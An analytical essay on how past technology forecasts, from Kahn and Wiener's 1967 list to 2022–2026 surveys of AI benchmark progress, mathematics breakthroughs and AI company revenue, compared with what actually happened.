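In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges from science and industry rate each forecast independently. A rating of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 something that might still happen, 4 a plain mistake and 5 a baffling one. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard.

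The best-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and many uses for lasers. Two of the four worst concerned human hibernation. The other two were the use of nuclear explosions for mining or generating power, and cheap ground-based missile defense.

Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) argues that they did expect about that share to come true. Kahn and Wiener followed the list with 25 "less likely" possibilities, on which they would have accepted odds between five to one against and five to one on. If the items on the main list were likelier than all of these, each needed a probability above 83%. If Muehlhauser is right, Kahn and Wiener were far too confident.

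Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those for computers and communication were accurate, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. He suggests that accurate forecasts were possible because forecasters in 1967 could already see long trends of rising capability and falling cost in computing.

In the late 1990s, the economist John Kay drew a bolder conclusion from an article version of the same forecasts. He argues in *The future is not what it used to be* that anyone projecting the past in 1966 would have underestimated electronics and overestimated nearly everything else. His example from transport shows how the recent past can mislead forecasters. In 1939 people usually crossed the Atlantic by ocean liner, and by 1969 they could do it in six hours by jet. A forecaster who expected a similar leap over the next 30 years would have imagined giant supersonic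 aircraft, as Kahn and Wiener did, but the flight in 1999 was essentially the same as in 1969.

Albright's scores fit what Kay says about the other fields, but they do not show that Kahn and Wiener underestimated electronics, because most of their computing forecasts came true. Kay himself calls those forecasts "surprisingly prescient". His evidence for underestimation is that they did not expect processing to become so small and cheap that people would own computers, and instead imagined terminals connected to a central machine.

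Scoring a list like this can't reveal such an omission. A forecast that something will exist by 2000 fails only if it is too optimistic, and an invention that arrives in 1975 instead of 1995 counts as a success. The 45% therefore shows how often Kahn and Wiener expected too much, but doesn't measure how often they underestimated progress.

### Scoring the date

Comparing the predicted date with the actual date can reveal forecasts that were too cautious. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Under this rule, 38 to 39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those for 11 years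 or more.

Forecasts that got the date wrong were as likely to be too early as too late. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were best at predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots again did better than the rest, although Fye and colleagues could not explain why from their data.

The original project verified 310 forecasts, and a 2012 extension raised the number to 1,055. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), six of the eight forecasting methods in the extension beat a random guess, and numerical trends again did best. But no combination of a forecast's features reliably predicted whether it would be right.

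*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same rule to 423 forecasts with horizons of at least ten years, from 16 documents that included the RAND study and *The Year 2000*. Trend analysis again beat expert opinion. Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead were no less accurate than forecasts for ten. But the rule allows an error of nine years on a 30-year forecast and only three on a ten-year one, which may hide a real decline in accuracy.

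Some results look much better. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as available if any developed country had a fully tested system, sold it commercially or used it, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76.

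| Type of military technology | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons against targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and aircraft | 0.66 |
| Weapons against visible targets | 0.50 |

The three information categories at the top averaged 0.87 and the physical ones 0.65, much the same pattern as Albright's. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because there are only 81 statements, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

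Kott and Perconti's 76% and Fye and colleagues' 14% differ at least partly because the studies used different scoring rules. Kott and Perconti ignored when a technology appeared, so a forecast still scored 1 if the technology arrived 15 years early. They also dropped vague statements and removed caveats from the original forecasts. Ignoring timing makes sense for an army deciding what research to fund, but it is less useful for judging whether people underrate the pace of change, because a forecast that was much too slow counts as a success.

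### Costs and other quantities

A forecast of a quantity can be too high or too low. Muehlhauser's later review, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), gives several precise examples. The table lists three of them alongside the RAND panel's population forecast.

| Forecast for 2000 | Year made | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population, RAND panel | 1964 | 5.1 billion | about 6.1 billion |
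| World population | 1980 | 6.35 billion | about 6.1 billion |
| Carbon dioxide in the air, parts per million | 1972 | 380 | about 370 |
| Power capacity in the European Economic Community, megawatts | 1967 | 370,000 | about 120,000 |

The last forecast must refer to nuclear power, because the starting figure for 1970 was only 3,700 megawatts. It assumed hundredfold growth in 30 years, and shows how badly a forecast can fail when it relies on rapid early growth continuing. The outcome figure covers the European Union's 15 members in 2000, a larger area than the forecast covered, so the true overestimate is greater than the two figures suggest.

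The RAND population panel made the opposite mistake. Its members expected birth control to spread, so they knowingly forecast less growth than a simple extension of the past trend. Their figures imply growth of about 1.4% a year, when population was then growing by about 2%. Continuing at 2% would have given about 6.4 billion, which is closer to the actual population than the panel's forecast. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, notes that the panel did not expect the population to reach 8 billion until 2100, but it had reached 7.8 billion by 2020.

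The clearest case of systematic underestimation is the falling cost of solar power and other energy technologies. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, compared two kinds of forecast with the actual costs in 2019 of six energy technologies. One kind came from experts who had given probability ranges for future costs. The other came from simple models that used only data available at the time. Wright's law, the basis of some of these models, relates cost to the total amount produced so far:

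cost = c × Q^(−b)

Q is total production, and c and b are constants fitted to past data. Each doubling of total production cuts the cost by the same percentage, multiplying it by 2^(−b). The other models used Moore's law, under which cost falls by the same percentage each year.

The models' ranges included the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central forecasts were closer to it. But for almost every technology, both sets of forecasts underestimated how far costs would fall. As with METR's time horizons after March 2025, following the trend would have given a better forecast, but one that was still too cautious. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was change across the whole energy sector, driven by government policy and by social and market forces.

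Solar panels have become roughly 20% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, a pattern known as Wright's law, so faster growth in production can speed up the fall in cost. A forecaster who knew this rate but expected four doublings would have forecast a cost of 41% of the starting level. If subsidies and Chinese factories produced seven doublings instead, the cost would fall to 21%. The forecast would have been too high because it underestimated how many panels people would build, even though it used the correct rate of cost decline.

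Energy forecasts do not always err in this direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews a 2022 tournament in which participants overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture.

### Amara's law

According to a popular saying, people expect too much of a new technology in the short run and too little in the long run. It is usually attributed to Roy Amara, a president of the Institute for the Future, the California research group that Helmer helped found in 1968. But the idea is older than that group. In *Libraries of the Future* (1965), the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider cited a modern maxim that people overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten.

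The pattern would follow if people expected steady, rapid gains from something that grows exponentially. Suppose a technology's effect starts at 1 and doubles every year, while people expect it to rise by 5 a year. After three years they expect 16 and get 8. After five years they expect 26 and get 32, and after eight years they expect 41 and get 256. Exponential growth bias alone would not produce this pattern, because it makes people guess too low almost from the start. Something else, such as excited publicity, would have to make them expect too much at first.

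In *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977), researchers asked contributors to a 1969 Delphi study to review their forecasts. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many contributors had become disillusioned with the project. Early predictions for self-driving cars and for AI in radiology were also too optimistic.

The second half has much weaker support. If it were generally true, events forecast for the distant future would tend to happen earlier than predicted. Mullins found that long-term forecasts were equally likely to put the date too early or too late. Even this result understates how often forecasts were too early, because it includes only events that have happened. It leaves out, for example, the Moon base that RAND's panel expected by 1984.

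Amara's saying is that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Most of Kahn and Wiener's innovations had still not arrived after 33 years, so their long-run error was mainly overestimation. Personal computers and solar power do fit the saying, but they are among the great successes, and people rarely apply it to failures such as human hibernation. A proper test would need both short-range and long-range forecasts of the same technologies, including ones that failed, and none of these scorings provides that.

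### Who keeps score, and which forecasts survive

When a forecast is vaguely worded, the judge has to decide what it meant. The RAND science panel forecast that a central data storage facility with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that this could have come true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. A judge who has used the internet will easily read it into the forecast, much as Fischhoff's students could not set aside the outcome of a war they had just read about. Conversely, a judge who knows that a project failed may forget how reasonable it once looked.

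Futurists who grade themselves tend to report high accuracy. Andy Hines writes on his blog Hinesight that he and his colleagues were about 67% accurate, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% for his own predictions. Albright's independent judges rated Kahn and Wiener's forecasts 45% accurate. The forecasts differ in difficulty, so the figures are not directly comparable. Muehlhauser thinks this problem affects nearly all the old records, because nobody asked ordinary informed people the same questions at the time. He is not convinced even by the random guesses used for comparison in Mullins's study, which he commissioned.

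The forecasts that people remember are an even worse sample. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* mentions Ken Olsen, the head of the computer maker DEC, who doubted that people needed computers at home. Olsen later said he had meant a central computer running the household. People still repeat the remark because it is funny coming from him, while thousands of dull, correct forecasts from the same years have been forgotten. Jokes about flying cars likewise keep overestimates in memory, so anyone can pick examples to argue that forecasters expect too little or too much.

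The scored records also contain few forecasts about society. One exception is *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), which compared American predictions from that period with the outcomes and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Experts did little better than anyone else, and predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. Mullins likewise found economic forecasts less accurate than those in any other field she studied, including technology.

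Forecasts of how widely a technology will be used can be too high or too low. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2007) reviewed five decades of American forecasts about factories. The systems for integrating production that forecasters promoted in the 1980s fell short of expectations, while factories adopted the internet in the 1990s much faster than forecasters had expected.

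The RAND automation panel made one of the few early forecasts about the social effects of intelligent machines. Its median forecast was that automation would displace a quarter of the workforce from office and service work in the 1970s. Nearly all the panelists considered unemployment from automation a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval. But American employment, including office employment, grew through the 1970s. The panel rated creating new kinds of jobs as the best remedy and thought it fairly likely to happen.

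## Forecasts of AI abilities, checked against what happened

Forecasts of AI capability are often easier to score than the 1960s forecasts, whose judges had to decide decades later what a phrase like "wide access" had meant. This is because many AI forecasts predict a benchmark result by a certain date, and the outcome is a published number. Many can also be checked within a year or two, so people who got one wrong could try again while the same technology was still improving.

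### Researchers in 2016 and the Metaculus questions

In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones, such as translating as well as a fluent human or beating the best players of the computer game StarCraft. The Brier score is a common way to score such answers. It is the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Moving all their dates later by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and moving them earlier by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.29, so a general correction for optimism or pessimism would not have helped.

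That result combines errors in opposite directions. According to a 2023 post on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, AI progressed more slowly in games and robotics than the researchers expected, and faster in language and programming.

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts into one, had similarly mixed results. In 2019 the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions there about AI progress, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Open Philanthropy published an analysis of where each true value fell within the range that forecasters had considered possible. A true value at the 90th percentile, for instance, means that forecasters had given a 90% chance to something lower. Over all the questions, the percentiles were spread evenly between 0 and 100, as expected if forecasts lean neither too high nor too low.

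The Metaculus forecasts tended to be too low for benchmark scores and too high for computing power and the number of research papers. The analyst doubted that the overestimates mattered much for AI, because the questions on computing power included a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations, and paper counts over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. Although the forecasts had no overall bias, they were barely better than spreading the probability evenly over every allowed answer.

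### Two benchmarks, 2021 to 2023

In mid-2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted AI results on two benchmarks that were then new and hard. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional subjects. The best AI system had scored 44% on it, compared with about 25% for guessing. MATH has problems from high school mathematics contests. The best system had scored about 7% on it, and the computer science students who tried it scored between 40% and 90%.

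The superforecasters expected the best MMLU score to reach 57% by June 2022, and it reached 68%. On MATH they expected 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best system scored 50%. They beat the no-change forecast on both benchmarks, but expected only about half of the rise on MMLU and a seventh of the rise on MATH. Extending a trend might not have improved their MATH forecast, because the paper that introduced the benchmark had reported that accuracy was growing very slowly as models got larger, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms.

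Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the superforecasters did, although he believed he was more optimistic than most of his colleagues. In mid-2022 he recorded new forecasts for July 2023. This time the outcomes fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, both near the middle.

That improvement did not extend to abilities without a score to track. When Grace repeated her survey, also in mid-2022, the researchers expected it to take years for AI to write a high school history essay or to answer factual questions better than an expert with a search engine. According to Planned Obsolescence, OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months.

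### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test from this period ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Participants went through four stages of discussion and, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, had incentives both to be accurate and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

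Four of the answers concerned what AI systems could do. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the outcome that occurred. QuALITY is a reading comprehension test, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for high school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
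| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| *Average* | *9.7%* | *24.6%* |

The four outcomes were closely related, because the same improvement in language models contributed to all of them. A person who underestimated that improvement would have been too low on every question. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of seeing all four would have been about 1 in 500 on the experts' figures and 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters', but their shared cause makes it higher. The four misses are closer to one mistake than to four, and one mistake is weak evidence by itself. The result matters mainly because superforecasters had made the same mistake on two of the same benchmarks in Steinhardt's contest a year earlier.

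In the same tournament, both groups expected too much of climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Across all questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

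The Forecasting Research Institute found that the tournament's participants did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individually they did not beat a no-change forecast or trend extrapolation. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably, with weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change forecast and none that they beat trend extrapolation. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly, which suits both simple methods. A no-change forecast would have done badly on AI benchmarks, where scores rose even more than the participants expected.

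### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a publication that explains AI developments, began a survey in which 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. They were an unusual group. Most had found the survey through the social network X or AI Digest's newsletter, and 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. About three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI, which scored the survey with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, calls this outlook fairly common among people who work on AI safety.

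About half of the questions were about benchmarks. The last column shows how often the outcome fell within people's 80% ranges, which should happen 80% of the time. Only 127 to 149 people gave a usable range for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
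| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 41% | 77% |

These forecasts were good, even in a year when the best FrontierMath score rose twentyfold from its value when the survey opened. The median was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two, and people's ranges were about as wide as they should have been.

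Some respondents had written down their reasons, which helps explain the misses. On Cybench, many had judged by how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because these might attract unwanted attention. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that companies tuned their models for the benchmark, and that scores usually climb quickly to the ceiling once they reach the steep part of an S-curve. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were sound and finds the lower result slightly puzzling.

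A single striking event can move a forecast too far, as happened with the FrontierMath benchmark. Weeks after it appeared, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and around 10% above it afterwards. An Epoch AI writer overestimated by more. In May 2025 he expected the score to pass 50% by the end of the year and considered 75% a reasonable guess.

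The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of its models' dangerous abilities. Respondents gave a 65% chance that it would raise the rating for acting autonomously, 60% for hacking and 30% for helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Many respondents had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with weapons, which is harder to judge from a chart than a benchmark score is.

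It isn't clear how much these results reflect good method and how much they reflect a group that already expected fast progress. One piece of evidence for method is that respondents who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts for the following year than the rest, but were no more accurate. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no relation to their beliefs about humanity's long-term risks.

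### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a broader group through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which will continue through 2028. Every month, the institute asks new questions of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and people who work on AI policy. Each answer is a probability or a range that the institute can later check against what happened.

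Most of the panel's questions are about 2027, 2030 or 2040, but AI has already progressed faster than some of the forecasts. In 2025, 23% of the experts and 6% of the public expected AI to have practically exhausted FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score had reached 94% by September 2026.

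Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, joined the panel in August 2025. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected, and 97% by 2030. AI had already scored 40% by the end of 2025. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average expert, superforecaster and member of the public, and AI reached 53% a year before that. Most panelists expected that by the end of 2026 AI could complete three-hour tasks with an 80% success rate, measured by METR's method. AI passed that mark in April. Todd had forecast six hours by the end of the year, which still looked about right in October.

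He judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that what the leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. The rule understates how far off some of them were. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025, and it did not.

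Todd is grading his own forecasts, which he calls rushed, and he chose which of his earlier statements to count. In three of his five formal forecasts, the outcome was within the range he gave or on course to be, and in the other two it was far above the range. Five forecasts from one person are weak evidence. The panel's forecasts are stronger evidence because hundreds of people made them before the outcome, and on these benchmarks they were far too low.

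In early 2025, the median forecast of AI Digest's respondents for FrontierMath was 40% by the end of that year. Oddly, several months later and with more evidence, Todd expected only 32% by the end of the next year, and most of the panel expected less. This may be partly because AI Digest's respondents saw OpenAI's own figure of about 24% for o3 as the starting score, whereas Epoch AI's tests of the same model gave about 19%.

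### Unsolved mathematics

Forecasts about research mathematics were much further off. In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve an unsolved problem like those on the Clay Mathematics Institute's list of seven Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. In 2025 LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of those seven by 2040. If the chance were the same every year, it would be about 8% by the end of 2026. Todd's own estimate was 7% by December 2027.

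An OpenAI model solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in September 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's AI model Claude. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line." The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, after running the proof through several independent checking programs, the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library wrote that they had "full confidence" in it (quoted in Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

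People with the best information had not expected the proof either. In August Claude had worked on a question closely related to the hypothesis and raised a known lower bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic as saying it did not expect the techniques behind that result to lead to a proof. The company may have been right about those techniques, because Alpöge's account of the discovery starts from a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. But a forecast based on one approach could not account for progress made through another.

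In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz collected predictions of when the hypothesis would be proved. Metaculus forecasters still expected a proof in the 2040s in July, and in about 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz notes that many of them don't update their numbers often, so their true expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had suggested "maybe 2050" 35 days before the proof. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford had been shocked when OpenAI proved a weaker version of the hypothesis in October. He told the Hindustan Times (*AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*) that the full proof was "several orders of magnitude more shocking."

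Mowshowitz also found successful predictions. In July, a user of X wrote that the hypothesis would be proved on 21 November, the day of the official confirmation. Another person won $200 on a 2024 bet that a proof would come by the end of 2026. When thousands of people guess dates, a few will be right by luck. The X user also predicted, in the same message, a February proof that scale is a dimension of space.

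This is a stronger test than most of the others in one respect. People had named the Riemann hypothesis decades earlier as a sign of very capable AI, so nobody could choose it as the target afterwards. When AI has solved many open problems, a sceptic can reasonably say that they were the ones that happened to be easy for it. But the proof still tests only one field, where a machine can check the answer. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability needed for such a proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and programming, and that models could master the hardest problems there while still struggling to plan a wedding.

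### What extending the trend can and can't do

The people whose forecasts improved had mostly started to extend measured trends. Todd attributes his early errors to two habits. Progress had sped up in 2024, and because he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. He also read benchmark scores as if every percentage point were an equal step, although a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both habits, and he says his later forecasts were more accurate.

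There is a standard way to take account of this and of the ceiling at 100%. A score p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), the ratio of tasks solved to tasks failed. If those odds grow by a constant factor,

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + bt

where t is time, b is the speed and a sets the starting level. The score then follows an S-curve between 0 and 100%.

At the end of 2025, the best score on FrontierMath was 41%. Someone forecasting the score nine months ahead could have put the score a year earlier at either 2% or 24%, depending on whether they measured from just before or just after OpenAI announced o3.

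| Starting score, a year earlier | Straight line | Constant growth in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 24% (after o3) | 53% | 55% |
| 2% (before o3) | 70% | 90% |
| *Actual score, September 2026* | *94%* | *94%* |

The two starting scores were only weeks apart, but switching between them changes the better method's forecast by 35 points. The choice of starting score matters more here than the choice of curve, and the data available in late 2025 didn't show which score to use. A cautious forecaster could have treated the jump from 2% to 24% as a one-off, while another could have treated it as typical of how such jumps happen.

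The trend can also change, and recently AI progress has sped up more often than it has slowed down. METR spent months in 2026 investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and concluded that the company's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. But forecasters can also expect too much acceleration, as Cotra did in March 2026 when she guessed that time horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

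### A slowdown that some people expected

Statistical models can also predict too little progress. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 9 February 2026) challenged METR's claim that time horizons were growing exponentially. METR had considered an S-curve but found that its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the 15 models that had each been the best of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to a version of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. They put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared. Their curve fitted the measured time horizons much more closely than METR's, with an average squared error of 27 compared with 340.

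That comparison is less decisive than it looks, because each curve does best on its own measure of error. Ge and colleagues measured errors in the time horizon itself, so misses on the newest models, with horizons of hours, counted far more than misses on the oldest, with horizons of seconds. METR had fitted its curve to the logarithm of the time horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for every model. An S-curve also has an extra adjustable number, which makes a close fit easier. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, and say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast.

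The paper's simple S-curve implied a limit of roughly two to four hours. An S-curve reaches half its limit at the inflection point, and the best time horizon at that point, in June 2025, was between one and two hours. By January 2026, before the paper appeared, the record was already about five hours.

Their more elaborate model is more interesting because it includes a reason for a slowdown. It separates a model's basic ability, which comes from training on large amounts of text, from its ability to reason in steps before answering, which companies began to train deliberately in 2024:

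time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are constants fitted to the data, and the base and reasoning parts each follow an S-curve. Because the parts multiply, one can drive growth as the other levels off, so the total keeps growing at a pace that looks exponential. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several S-curves behaves this way until the last curve passes its inflection point, after which the product flattens. They placed the inflection point of the base part in November 2024 and that of the reasoning part in June 2026. Their forecast stayed close to METR's until about July 2026 and then plateaued.

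In November 2026 METR reported a time horizon of 27 hours, which rules out a plateau at a few hours even allowing for its change of tasks. Time horizons were by then doubling about every 3.6 months, faster than the seven-month doubling that Ge and colleagues had argued against. The S-curve forecast underestimated progress more than extending METR's trend line would have.

Others who accepted the faster growth also expected it to end soon. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, could not keep taking a rapidly rising share of computing power. The slowdown had not come by November 2026, but the forecast also covers 2027.

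Ge and colleagues may still be right about the mechanism. Epoch AI found that several measures of capability sped up around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, so a new technique seems to have restarted growth. If each technique runs out, continued exponential growth depends on finding the next one in time, and no curve fitted to past scores can show whether that will happen. The forecast was wrong about either when the existing techniques would run out or whether another would replace them.

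### Which forecasts get a score

On benchmarks, people have underestimated AI capability much more often than they have overestimated it, partly because of how forecasting questions are written and answered.

When forecasts have distant dates, the ones that were too slow are found out first. A forecast is known to be too slow as soon as the event happens early, but it can't be called too fast until its date has passed. The researchers who said 2054 for a famous mathematics problem have already been proved wrong, while people who now expect AI to cure most diseases by 2035 can't be counted as wrong until then. For a fair count, forecasts should be compared only once their full period has passed, as in the AI Digest survey, where every question covered the same year. Its errors were much smaller and went both ways.

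Question writers also prefer subjects where they expect something to happen. A benchmark that interests forecasters is usually new and hard, so the first scores are near zero and have little room to fall. Companies also work to improve their scores on the tests that everyone watches. Naam adds that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks over messy real work. Forecasts of how AI does on real projects could have a different record, as the lower figures from OpenAI's research suggest.

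A ceiling on scores has the opposite effect, because it hides underestimates. A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, and faulty questions may keep it lower. Once the FrontierMath score reaches 94%, nobody can underestimate later scores by much. Todd's forecast of 97% for 2030 will probably look excellent, even though his forecast for an earlier date was about a third of that score, and AI was already near the top by then.

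Time horizons have no such limit in principle, but the tasks used to measure them do, and most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less. In May 2026 the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Anthropic's newest model had solved practically everything METR had prepared, at least at the 50% success rate. He thought this showed that 50% was a low bar, since there was still plenty of room for improvement at 80% and even more at 95%. His point about reliability is fair, but it doesn't justify forecasts of slow progress, because most of LEAP's panelists also forecast too low at the 80% level.

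Even perfect forecasts of scores on existing benchmarks would reveal little about some of the abilities that matter. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gave an example in 2025. Someone who studied speech recognition scores in 2013 might have predicted the scores for 2015, but could not have learned from them that reading comprehension would take off after 2016. By 2018 language models beat people on one reading test but were still useless for most tasks. The post added that tests hard enough for the systems of 2027 did not yet exist. People who want to forecast AI capability for 2029 must likewise choose between precise questions about tests that will probably be too easy for AI by then and vague questions about abilities that nobody yet knows how to score.

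## Forecasts of AI's use and social effects, checked against what happened

Forecasts of AI benchmark scores have been too low far more often than too high. But a score can rise without anyone paying for the system or changing how they work, so forecasts of use and social effects must be checked separately. There are fewer of these forecasts to check, and the data on outcomes are less precise, because they come from surveys and company accounts that economists sometimes revise after the forecasters have answered.

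### What AI companies earned in 2025

Respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast benchmark results well but underestimated AI companies' revenue. They forecast the combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The organisers showed them a current figure of $4.7 billion. Their median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion, according to Epoch AI. Only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges contained the outcome, the lowest share for any question that asked for ranges.

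The survey's $4.7 billion revenue figure was out of date. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, but the figure used OpenAI's revenue from August. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion, with $5.5 billion for OpenAI and $0.9 billion for Anthropic. Judging by their written reasons, many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew by a factor of about 4.8.

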